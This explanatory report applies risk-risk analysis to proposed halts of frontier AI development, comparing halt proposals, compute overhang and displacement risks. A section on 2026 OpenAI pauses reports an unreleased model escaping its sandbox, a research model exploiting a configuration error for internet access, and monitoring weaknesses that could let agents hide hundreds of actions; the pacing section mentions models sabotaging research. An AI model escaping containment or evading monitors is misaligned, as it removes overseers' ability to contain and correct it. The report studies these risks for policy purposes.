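# Risk-risk analysis of an AI halt: weighing the risks of stopping against the risks of going on

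## What risk-risk analysis compares

A safety measure that lowers one risk often raises another, and risk-risk analysis is a method for judging whether the exchange is worthwhile. Lawyers, economists and risk analysts developed it in the late twentieth century for American health, safety and environmental regulation, usually of things like pesticides, drugs and car parts. It can also be applied to proposals to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A halt might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also cause other harms, or delay the catastrophe and make it worse.

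Airbags are a good first case because a regulator counted both the lives they saved and the people they killed. In 1997 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US vehicle safety rules, reported that since airbags were introduced in the 1980s, driver-side bags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side bags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The legal scholar Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, includes these figures among many examples of protective rules that do some harm ("iatrogenic" is the medical word for injuries that treatment causes). The driver-side bag saved about 79 people for each one it killed, and the passenger-side bag about five. Unlike the driver-side bag, the passenger-side bag also shifted risk from one group to another, saving adults but killing children.

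The target risk is the one a measure is meant to reduce. For airbags, it is death in a crash. A countervailing risk is one that the measure creates or increases, such as injury from the inflating bag. A measure may also reduce a risk it wasn't meant to address, which is called an ancillary benefit. For example, if a rule limiting carbon dioxide emissions leads power companies to burn less coal, people downwind also breathe less soot. A full comparison weighs the fall in the target risk, plus any ancillary benefits, against the countervailing risks.

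### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. Its typology classifies new risks by whether they are of the same kind as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review by the environmental lawyer Esty, summarises the typology.

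| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of risk** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of risk** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Surgery on the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, is a case of risk offset. Surgeons operate to prevent strokes, but the operation itself causes some strokes in the same patients, so an analyst can simply subtract the strokes caused from the strokes prevented.

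Chlorinating drinking water is an example of risk substitution. Chlorine kills the microbes that cause waterborne disease, but it may give some of the same drinkers cancer. Because the harms differ, one risk can't be subtracted from the other until someone decides how many infections are as bad as one cancer. Which risk is the target and which is countervailing also depends on the measure being considered. If an official proposes using less chlorine, cancer is the target risk and infection is the countervailing risk. By Esty's account, a chapter of *Risk vs. Risk* concluded that the extra disease from this proposal would probably far outweigh the benefit.

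The risk analyst Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, illustrates risk transfer with a 1981 study by Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani, which compared nine systems for controlling liquid and gaseous discharges from a French nuclear plant. With eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the system received a larger radiation dose than it spared the public, and in two cases the ratio was 400 to 1. Whipple did not conclude that the systems were a mistake. A transfer can be defensible even where the total dose goes up, because workers know about the danger, agree to it and receive pay for it in ways that neighbours do not.

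Cleaning up a hazardous waste site can reduce cancers among residents while increasing fatal accidents among the clean-up crew, which is an example of risk transformation. Wiener cautions that the crew would otherwise have worked other jobs that also carry a risk of accidents, so the comparison should count only the additional risk from the clean-up.

A single measure can fall into several categories. The driver-side airbag is an offset because it endangers the same people it protects. The passenger-side airbag is a transfer to the extent that it saves adults at the expense of children.

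These risks often arise indirectly. In the early 1970s the US Consumer Product Safety Commission hurried through a rule that led manufacturers to treat children's pyjamas with a fire retardant called TRIS. Some five years later, Whipple recounts, concern shifted to the risk of cancer from absorbing the chemical through the skin. A protective measure can also create risk by changing how people behave. Whipple cites Gilbert White's research on American dams, which stopped most floods and so encouraged people to settle on the flood plains. Floods became rarer, but those that got past the dams did more damage than earlier floods had. According to John Graham's analysis in *Risk vs. Risk*, fuel-economy rules create risks in several ways. People drive more because cars that use less petrol are cheaper to run, and they keep old cars longer because the rules make new ones more expensive. The smaller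 cars that manufacturers build to comply also protect their occupants less well in a crash.

Wiener lists many more cases, from asbestos bans to police chases, but doesn't vouch for any of them individually. He writes that some such claims are surely exaggerated, and he thinks risk regulation has done more good than harm overall.

### The risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener borrowed a diagram from microeconomics to show what choices a regulator has. Economists draw a production possibility frontier to show the combinations of two goods that a society can produce if it wastes nothing. The risk protection frontier shows combinations of protection against two risks. In Wiener's version, the vertical axis shows protection against the target risk, and the horizontal axis shows protection against the countervailing risk. The curve slopes downward because, on the frontier, more protection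 against one risk means less protection against the other.

The airbag of the 1990s sits high on that curve, protecting adults well and children poorly. If manufacturers make the bag inflate less forcefully, or owners disconnect it, they move down along the curve, so fewer children die but more adults do. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many die in each group and on how much weight the children's deaths are given. A better "smart" airbag would move the whole curve outward, so that fewer children and fewer adults die. Wiener calls such an option risk-superior.

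His main historical example is surgery. In mid-nineteenth-century Britain, between 25 and 60 per cent of civilian amputations ended in death from an infection caught in hospital, so a patient with gangrene risked death with or without the operation. In 1870 Joseph Lister reported that, with his antiseptics, the death rate after amputation at one hospital had fallen from 45 to 15 per cent. Antiseptics brought a new tradeoff, because those strong enough to kill bacteria also damaged the patient's tissue. Lister spent two decades trying milder compounds, and surgeons later turned to sterilising their instruments with heat beforehand. Finding risk-superior options takes money and time, and London surgeons resisted Lister's antiseptics for about twenty years.

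The balance can also shift without a new invention. Smallpox vaccination became compulsory in England in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948. By then the vaccine was causing more cases than the nearly extinct virus, but only because the target risk had shrunk so far.

### Why institutions neglect side effects

A single capable decision-maker who bore the full consequences of both risks would have no obvious reason to neglect either one. Wiener therefore looks for the cause of neglect in how institutions divide their work, using evidence from hospitals. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed more than 30,000 patient records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. Medical care had caused an injury in 3.7 per cent of hospital stays, and about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Yet 72.3 per cent of the injuries involved no error by a physician. Wiener puts most of the blame on fragmentation,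 as when a specialist prescribes a drug without learning of an allergy that another department has on file.

Governments split up risks in much the same way. Clean-air rules may lead a factory to put its waste into water or landfill, which a different office regulates, and the air regulator has little incentive to follow the waste there. Regulators can also split up risks by considering them at different times, as they did with artificial sweeteners. Animal tests at the time seemed to show that saccharin was more dangerous than cyclamate. Canada banned saccharin and kept cyclamate, while the United States banned cyclamate and kept saccharin. Whipple suggests that American regulators made this choice because they considered the two substances separately, several years apart, under a legal assumption that they should eliminate cancer risks in food additives rather than compare them.

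Divided jurisdiction is only part of Wiener's explanation. Sudden, visible disasters also attract more attention than slow harms; Esty contrasts the outcry over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with the muted response to pollution from coal. Organised groups speak up, while the people who bear the side effects may not know that they are affected, as when a well-connected neighbourhood fights off an incinerator and it is built in a poorer one. Analysis also takes time, and the target risk keeps doing damage in the meantime. Esty found this explanation convincing, but he thought Graham and Wiener's advice to treat "the whole patient" was weak because it was too abstract. He preferred Stephen Breyer's plan for a small central group of experts with authority across agencies.

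A subtler bias comes from how regulators handle uncertainty. They often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about a target risk, reasoning that it is "better safe than sorry". Wiener objects that this protects people only if the remedy is harmless. He cites the policy scholar Howard Margolis, who described a double standard in which officials take a target risk to be as bad as the flimsiest evidence allows, but a countervailing risk to be only as bad as hard evidence proves. Stricter regulation based on this double standard can increase the total danger. Pessimism about both risks would be fairer, though Wiener would prefer to exaggerate neither.

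### "Do no harm" and "ignore side effects"

According to Wiener, a regulator should choose the option that maximizes ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. Measured in lives, this difference is 1,500 − 19 = 1,481 for the driver-side airbag and 164 − 32 = 132 for the passenger-side airbag.

Read strictly, the medical maxim "first, do no harm" permits only options with a ΔCR of zero. It would have ruled out both airbags, which together produced a net gain of more than 1,600 lives. No physician follows the rule strictly, because nearly every effective treatment harms someone.

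In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended something close to a rule of ignoring side effects. He argued that agencies cannot analyse everything and do better to neglect even some important consequences, because every interest has a watchdog elsewhere in government that will object. Wiener replies that many interests have no watchdog, especially those of a diffuse public or of people without political power, so the rule would allow unlimited harm to them.

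American courts have moved towards a middle position. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a regulation is not "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good, and Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, trace later decisions that build on it. In Wiener's notation, the test requires ΔTR to exceed ΔCR. He accepts this as a minimum but points out that it doesn't help in choosing among options that all pass. The passenger-side airbag passes, for example, but a better airbag may have been possible.

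Analysis takes time and effort, so Wiener adds a second condition, which is to minimize the combined total of the effort spent deliberating and the harm from mistakes made by not deliberating. More study is justified when the stakes are high, and less when the decision is urgent. Subtracting one risk from another is a simplification, because risks differ in kind and in certainty, and how much weight each deserves has to be argued separately. Wiener insists that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable because of its size alone. Patients, for example, accept dangerous radiation to treat a brain tumour but refuse a headache cure that causes mild nausea.

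### Lost income is a separate matter

Some economists have also used "risk-risk analysis" to mean accounting for the deaths that regulation causes by making people poorer, on the grounds that poorer households spend less on their health and die younger. The effect may be large. Whipple took an estimate that rising national income accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in world life expectancy between 1938 and 1963 and applied it to the United States from 1970 to 1983. He calculated that rising income had added slightly less than half a year of life, equivalent to roughly 50,000 fewer deaths a year, though he stressed that this figure was imprecise.

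Wiener distinguishes this from countervailing risk, again using the hospital example. Triage is necessary because care given to one patient is unavailable to another, whereas side effects would occur even if medicine were free and unlimited. Similarly, a harm from regulation is a countervailing risk if it would remain even if compliance cost nothing. Weatherstripping, for example, creates a countervailing risk without any loss of income, because it saves a household money but traps radon, a radioactive gas, indoors. According to an estimate that Whipple quotes, a 20 per cent cut in the air leaking into houses would produce about 200 extra lung cancers per million people over a lifetime. The distinction also guards against double counting, because an analyst who enters both forgone income in dollars and the deaths resulting from it has counted one loss twice.

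### From US guidance to frontier AI

American agencies have had official guidance on this for more than twenty years in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that reviews major regulations. Under the 2003 text, agencies should look beyond a rule's direct benefits and costs to any important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks. For example, stricter fuel economy standards for light trucks may cut refinery emissions, an ancillary benefit, but may also make the trucks less safe, a countervailing risk. Agencies should first list such effects. They may ignore those that are minor or highly speculative, and should concentrate on any that could change the ranking of the main options.

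OMB replaced that text in November 2023. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, thought research on benefit-cost analysis had by then grown enough to justify an update. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 circular. In March 2026 Graham and Noe described most of the Biden administration's regulatory-review agenda as already repealed. The 2003 text therefore appears to be in force in late 2026. The version matters for any measure with effects abroad. The 2023 text recommended a global point of view, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes, whereas under the 2003 text agencies concentrate on people in the United States and report foreign effects separately.

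Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A halt would be a binding stop to that work beyond a stated level of capability or computing power, and its target risk is a catastrophe caused by frontier AI. A halt suits risk-risk analysis because it could have side effects outside the enforcer's remit, such as in medicine, military affairs or countries that never agreed to it. Circular A-4 would not bind Congress or treaty negotiators, and its allowance for skipping speculative effects is of little use when the target risk is itself speculative. The test of whether an effect could change the ranking of the options is more useful here. The airbag regulator had a decade of crashes to count, but a halt has no such record, so much of the analysis depends on specifying exactly what would stop, for whom, and what would happen otherwise.

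## Specifying the halt and the alternative to it

People who argue about "a halt" to AI often have different measures in mind, with different side effects. Before comparing risks, an analyst has to specify six features of the halt: whom it binds, which activities it stops, what happens to the computing power it frees, how long it lasts, who enforces it and how, and what ends it.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

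The best-known early proposal left several of these questions open. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 27,000 signatures by that May, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, but the labs did not pause. The pause was meant to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter gave no method of verification and did not specify whether training could restart after six months if the protocols weren't ready.

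*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much longer halt in far more detail. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to MIRI's *Summary*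 of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones on the same scale.

A limit on computing power would not hold for long by itself. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would fall under the 10²⁴ limit in about two years, and in a little over six it would need too little computation to be monitored. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

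Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so enforcement would start with the chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks against anyone who still tried to build superintelligence. The halt might last for decades. The conditions for lifting it could include years of demonstrated success in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, though MIRI adds that the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the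 means to build superintelligence.

By 2026 much of the debate had moved to pacing, which means slowing frontier development by rule without stopping it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to the American think tank IFP. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was for the ability to slow down later, and IFP found it broad enough to cover many different policies.

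In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower capability gains. He argued that this could allow a year or two for alignment, testing and learning how models work internally, according to the economist Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that the essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

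The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out the most specific pacing rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the employees' letter. The paper gives four options for American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers (inference). The group sees this as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

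Compute floors would instead reserve a minimum share of computing power for customers, perhaps 70 per cent, and another for safety research, perhaps 25 per cent. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with a few exceptions. Auditors would then not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors.

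A lag rule would let companies use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor's goals.

The last option is a monthly risk cap. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if governments run it well, but also the easiest for a hostile or incompetent government to misuse. It admits that 1 per cent is enormous. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

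| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it stops | Use of freed computing power | How long | Enforcement | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | All AI labs | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not specified | At least six months | Labs' own agreement, or a government moratorium | Unclear; shared safety protocols are the aim |
| International moratorium (2025) | US, China and as many other states as possible | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Running existing models; approved narrow systems | Possibly decades | Monitored chips, inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
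| Temporary pause (2026) | US frontier companies | All improvement of frontier models | Serving customers | Until another rule is ready | Audits of computing use | The start of another pacing rule |
| Compute floors (2026) | US frontier companies | Most capability research | Customers and published safety research | Open | Auditors inside companies; publication | Government adjusts the shares as capabilities change |
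| Lag on research models (2026) | US frontier companies | Use of recent models in AI research | No requirement | Open | Auditors review how companies use models | Not specified |
| Monthly risk cap (2026) | US frontier companies | Anything that takes risk above the cap | Company's choice | Open | Independent risk assessors | Company may advance whenever its risk is low enough |

Among the 2026 options, only the temporary pause is a halt. The other three let frontier development continue more slowly or under conditions.

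Two pauses that stop the same activity can have different effects on safety. Gan models a lab that normally uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest for customers. If a regulator makes the lab use all its computing power for customers, its safety research stops too. If the half used for capability research goes to safety research instead, safety's share rises to 55 per cent, but the regulator has to check that the work really is about safety.

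The dividing line also needs more detail than "the current frontier". The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* distinguishes between freezing each company at its present level and letting laggards catch up with the leader. Freezing each company protects the leader's advantage. If laggards can catch up, the most capable systems still stop improving, but more companies end up with systems at that level.

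### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause was partial, covering two weeks of reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks) for models intended for release, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

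The following month a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time, the Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-using work across its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments to find weaknesses it could repair. One weakness was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

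In both cases a single company decided what to stop, policed itself and judged when it was safe to restart. Outsiders could see only part of this. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop and restart within weeks. They are weak evidence about the side effects of a halt lasting years, because 11 days is too short for a rival to close a lead of several months or for much unused computing power to build up.

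An international halt would need at least the American and Chinese governments to take part. Axios reported in September that the two had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The dialogue doesn't itself limit anyone's AI training, but IFP wants Washington to use it to draft joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

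### What would happen without a halt

An analysis should define the alternative to a halt as carefully as the halt itself. That alternative should be continued development under the rules and company policies that are likely to exist. A different baseline can skew the result, since a halt easily looks good against a reckless race or bad against a future in which AI cures diseases and nothing goes wrong.

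That forecast can start from today's rules. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Light-Touch" scenario in which private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. They rate its risks of misuse and of losing control of AI as high, and its risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as medium. Both work at MIRI and favour a halt, so a sceptic may discount these ratings. They also expect the scenario to be unstable, because governments will step in as AI becomes more important to their militaries and economies. That prediction does not depend on supporting a halt.

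IFP, which is much warier of slowing AI down, also expects governments to act if serious harms appear. It worries that they would respond badly, for example by banning AI data centres altogether. Going on without a planned halt could therefore still lead to a hasty one.

The forecast should also include voluntary restraint. OpenAI paused without any binding rule, so any risk those pauses removed doesn't count as a benefit of a halt. Gan compares each pacing rule with an unregulated lab running at full speed. This benchmark is convenient for a model, but it would exaggerate the benefit of a real rule if companies were going to slow down anyway.

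Analysts also need to assess both courses over the same time horizon, and it has to extend well past the end of the halt. Suppose, for illustration, that building the next generation of AI carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a ten-year halt delays this risk without reducing it. Over ten years, the halt seems to cut the risk from 10 per cent to zero. Over thirty years, with development restarting after the tenth, the risk is 10 per cent either way. If researchers used the halt to bring the later risk down to 4 per cent, only the longer comparison would show the true reduction of 6 percentage points. Benefits need the same horizon as risks, because counting thirty years of delayed medicines but only ten years of avoided catastrophe would bias the analysis against the halt.

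An analyst also has to count the same population on both sides of the comparison. An AI catastrophe could kill people worldwide, and a halt could delay treatments worldwide. An analyst can defend a national count, like that of the 2003 Circular A-4, or a global one, but shouldn't use a global count for the target risk and a national one for the side effects.

### One country or all

Changing one of the six features can change which countervailing risks apply. For example, if a halt binds only the United States, the most obvious side effect is that a developer elsewhere takes the lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might do so in around six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and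 using American algorithms, and a halt would leave them with less to copy.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause by treaty, accepts that a national pause could backfire by letting a less cooperative country build human-level AI first (*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*). The list of risks from a US-only halt should therefore include a less careful developer at the frontier and a loss of American military and diplomatic influence.

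If the halt binds every country, those risks shrink to the danger from secret projects and states that refuse to join, but other risks grow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. Attacks on a forbidden data centre could start a war.

A global halt could also last much longer than an American one. The AI Futures Project estimates that an American rule could gain about a year at most if China did not follow, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Harms that grow with time, such as delayed medicines or a build-up of unused computing power, would therefore weigh much more heavily against a global halt.

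## Listing the ways a halt could raise AI risk

Some side effects of a halt could make an AI catastrophe more likely. Unused computing power could build up and speed development once the halt ended. Less careful developers could take the lead. Safety researchers could lose the chance to study the systems that matter most. A failed halt could also make a better one harder to achieve.

In Graham and Wiener's typology, most of these are risk offsets, because an AI catastrophe large enough to threaten everyone would harm the same people no matter who caused it. An analyst can therefore measure them on the same scale as the benefits of a halt.

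Two writers set out most of these worries in 2023. One of them, the AI researcher Nora Belrose, opposed a pause. She expected any pause that governments actually adopted to bind only some countries, leave chip development unrestricted and end abruptly. She thought it would weaken safety research, make later progress more sudden and push development towards places with looser rules.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would have liked a worldwide pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built transformative systems soon. He was much less sure about a partial pause, which he thought campaigners might get instead. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

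### Compute overhang

During a halt on training, chipmakers keep improving their chips, researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation, and companies keep collecting data. The most capable model stays the same while the means to build a stronger one accumulate. This buildup is the compute overhang, and developers can use all of it at once when the halt ends. Capabilities that would have arrived over several years might then arrive in months, leaving researchers little time to test each system and correct its faults before the next. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that the world would have missed the chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between.

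An overhang adds danger because AI capabilities jump suddenly when the halt ends, not because they end up higher than they would have been without it. A developer coming out of a two-year halt has, at most, the chips and methods it would have had by then anyway. Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps, so she saw an overhang as a very serious drawback. It matters much less to someone who thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would be disastrous whether it arrived suddenly or gradually.

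Belrose estimated the build-up from the price of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. PauseAI reprints her calculation and calls an overhang a serious concern, although it thinks there are strong arguments that one is unlikely.

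Progress in algorithms during a halt may be a bigger problem than progress in chips. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given capability would fall almost 16-fold in 2.5 years, while a given sum would buy only twice as much computing power. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly in a halt, because researchers test new methods by training models. But if the halt covered only large training runs, they could still test methods with small ones.

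The number of chips matters as well as their quality. Gan cites an estimate that the computation used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a 32-fold increase every 2.5 years. Cheaper computing explains only a doubling in that time, so most of the increase must have come from companies spending more on each run. A ban on large training runs would remove one reason to buy chips, but companies would still need them to serve customers and could switch them back to training later.

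The AI Futures Project warns that during the temporary pause it proposes, customers' payments could keep funding new data centres, companies could generate training data for later use, and engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

Long international halts carry the most risk of an overhang. The AI Futures Project fears that if such an agreement collapsed, the computing power it had kept away from AI research could produce a very fast "takeoff", or rise to superhuman capability. A domestic pause of a year or so leaves less time for an overhang to build up. If a halt lasted for decades, many of the people facing the restart would belong to a later generation, so the overhang would partly be a risk transfer to them.

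Supporters of a halt reply that it could cover hardware too. PauseAI wants to stop relevant improvements in computing, and Karnofsky's ideal pause would have stopped companies from building more of the chips most useful for large training runs. A commenter on his post doubted that the public would accept this. The commenter thought a hardware ban strong enough to last more than ten years would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia and seriously damage the chip manufacturer TSMC.

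PauseAI also argues that nobody should restart until they know how to build AI safely. That condition covers a planned restart, but not a halt that collapses. Extra chips do not force anyone to go faster. Gan shows that a lab restarting late could keep to its original schedule by using a smaller share of its computing power, though it might not choose to if a rival were close behind.

Belrose assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it, which looks less certain in 2026. The AI Futures Project forecasts that, at full speed, AI would go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in only 18 months. Noahpinion's more cautious *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but considers it less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities.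 If progress will be sudden with or without a halt, an overhang adds less danger than Belrose supposed.

### Displacement to less cautious developers

When a halt binds only some developers, the others keep working, and money and talent may move to them. In time they reach the frontier. If they take fewer precautions than the developers who stopped, a catastrophe becomes more likely.

Belrose describes several ways a pause could raise AI risk. Illegal labs in a country that had paused could rent computing power abroad. The researchers least concerned about safety could join foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause could invest heavily to get ahead while they had the chance. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security would push work into military projects, which would have less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety research.

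Even a halt that binds every company equally could change which companies lead. PauseAI acknowledges that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that a pause might give less safety-minded companies time to catch up. It replies that this matters only if the pause ends on a fixed date. If development resumes only when developers can prove their systems safe, PauseAI argues, a careless company should not be able to build a dangerous system.

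Displacement is a risk offset if the resulting catastrophe would be global, but a risk transfer if it would be a smaller disaster confined to the country where a careless developer worked.

#### How long a leader could stop

The time available depends on how far ahead the leader is. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up with the United States, so the United States would have about that long if it halted alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also uses 12 months, but it takes the figure from the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent support for the estimate.

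Leads between companies are smaller. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which company is ahead and puts any lead at "a small number of months". A leader that pauses for less time than its lead, and restarts when a rival catches up, avoids most of the displacement risk. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive for that reason, but it cannot last long in a close race.

Stopping one developer may also leave the dangerous capability available elsewhere. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it said people could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue in rival systems. The company had an interest in saying so, and the order concerned finished models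 rather than training.

#### Whether a lead lasts anyway

People who warn about displacement assume that the present leader's advantage is worth protecting. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) challenges the related belief that a burst of lightly regulated development can produce a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close. He calls this belief the "Durable Lead Assumption."

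Abiri relies on figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with $9.3 billion for China.

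He attributes the convergence partly to falling costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model that matched one of OpenAI's, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. Knowledge also spreads through published models and people changing jobs. Nearly two-thirds of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others can build on) released in 2023 were open source, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

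The test scores may make the two countries look closer than they are. A gap in scores shrinks automatically as both models approach full marks, and it doesn't show how many months separate them. The AI Futures Project's 2026 estimate of four to eight months suggests that the United States still has a lead, though a short one.

Abiri was arguing against deregulation, and his evidence has mixed implications for a halt. If a lead disappears within months whatever a country does, sacrificing safety to keep it makes little sense. But a short lead means that a country halting alone would soon lose its place at the frontier. Rivals catch up partly by building on the leader's discoveries, so a halt would slow them too.

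The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so if the companies race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead.

#### Whether rivals would keep going

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses a simple example to show that the incentive to race may be weaker than that. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is certain to race, the first country has a strong reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the chance of extinction from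 10 to 50 per cent, which may be far too much risk to accept for the sake of winning.

Both racing and mutual restraint can then be stable, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that assumes its rival will race can help to bring the race about. The percentages are invented. Carlsmith also points out that the argument fails if one side does not believe in the danger. That side would race regardless and might not want an agreement.

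AI development could continue in secret during a global halt. PauseAI argues that large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and such distinctive buildings. It adds that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the chip supply to keep GPUs from uncooperative states. It also thinks that groups without government backing would need at least a decade longer than the big technology companies to gather enough resources in secret.

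These arguments are strongest early in a halt, because a dangerous training run needs fewer chips and becomes easier to conceal as algorithms improve. Someone who had stolen an existing model could also improve it without a large run. In 2023, this possibility made Karnofsky uneasy about training even slightly bigger models.

### Safety research without new frontier models

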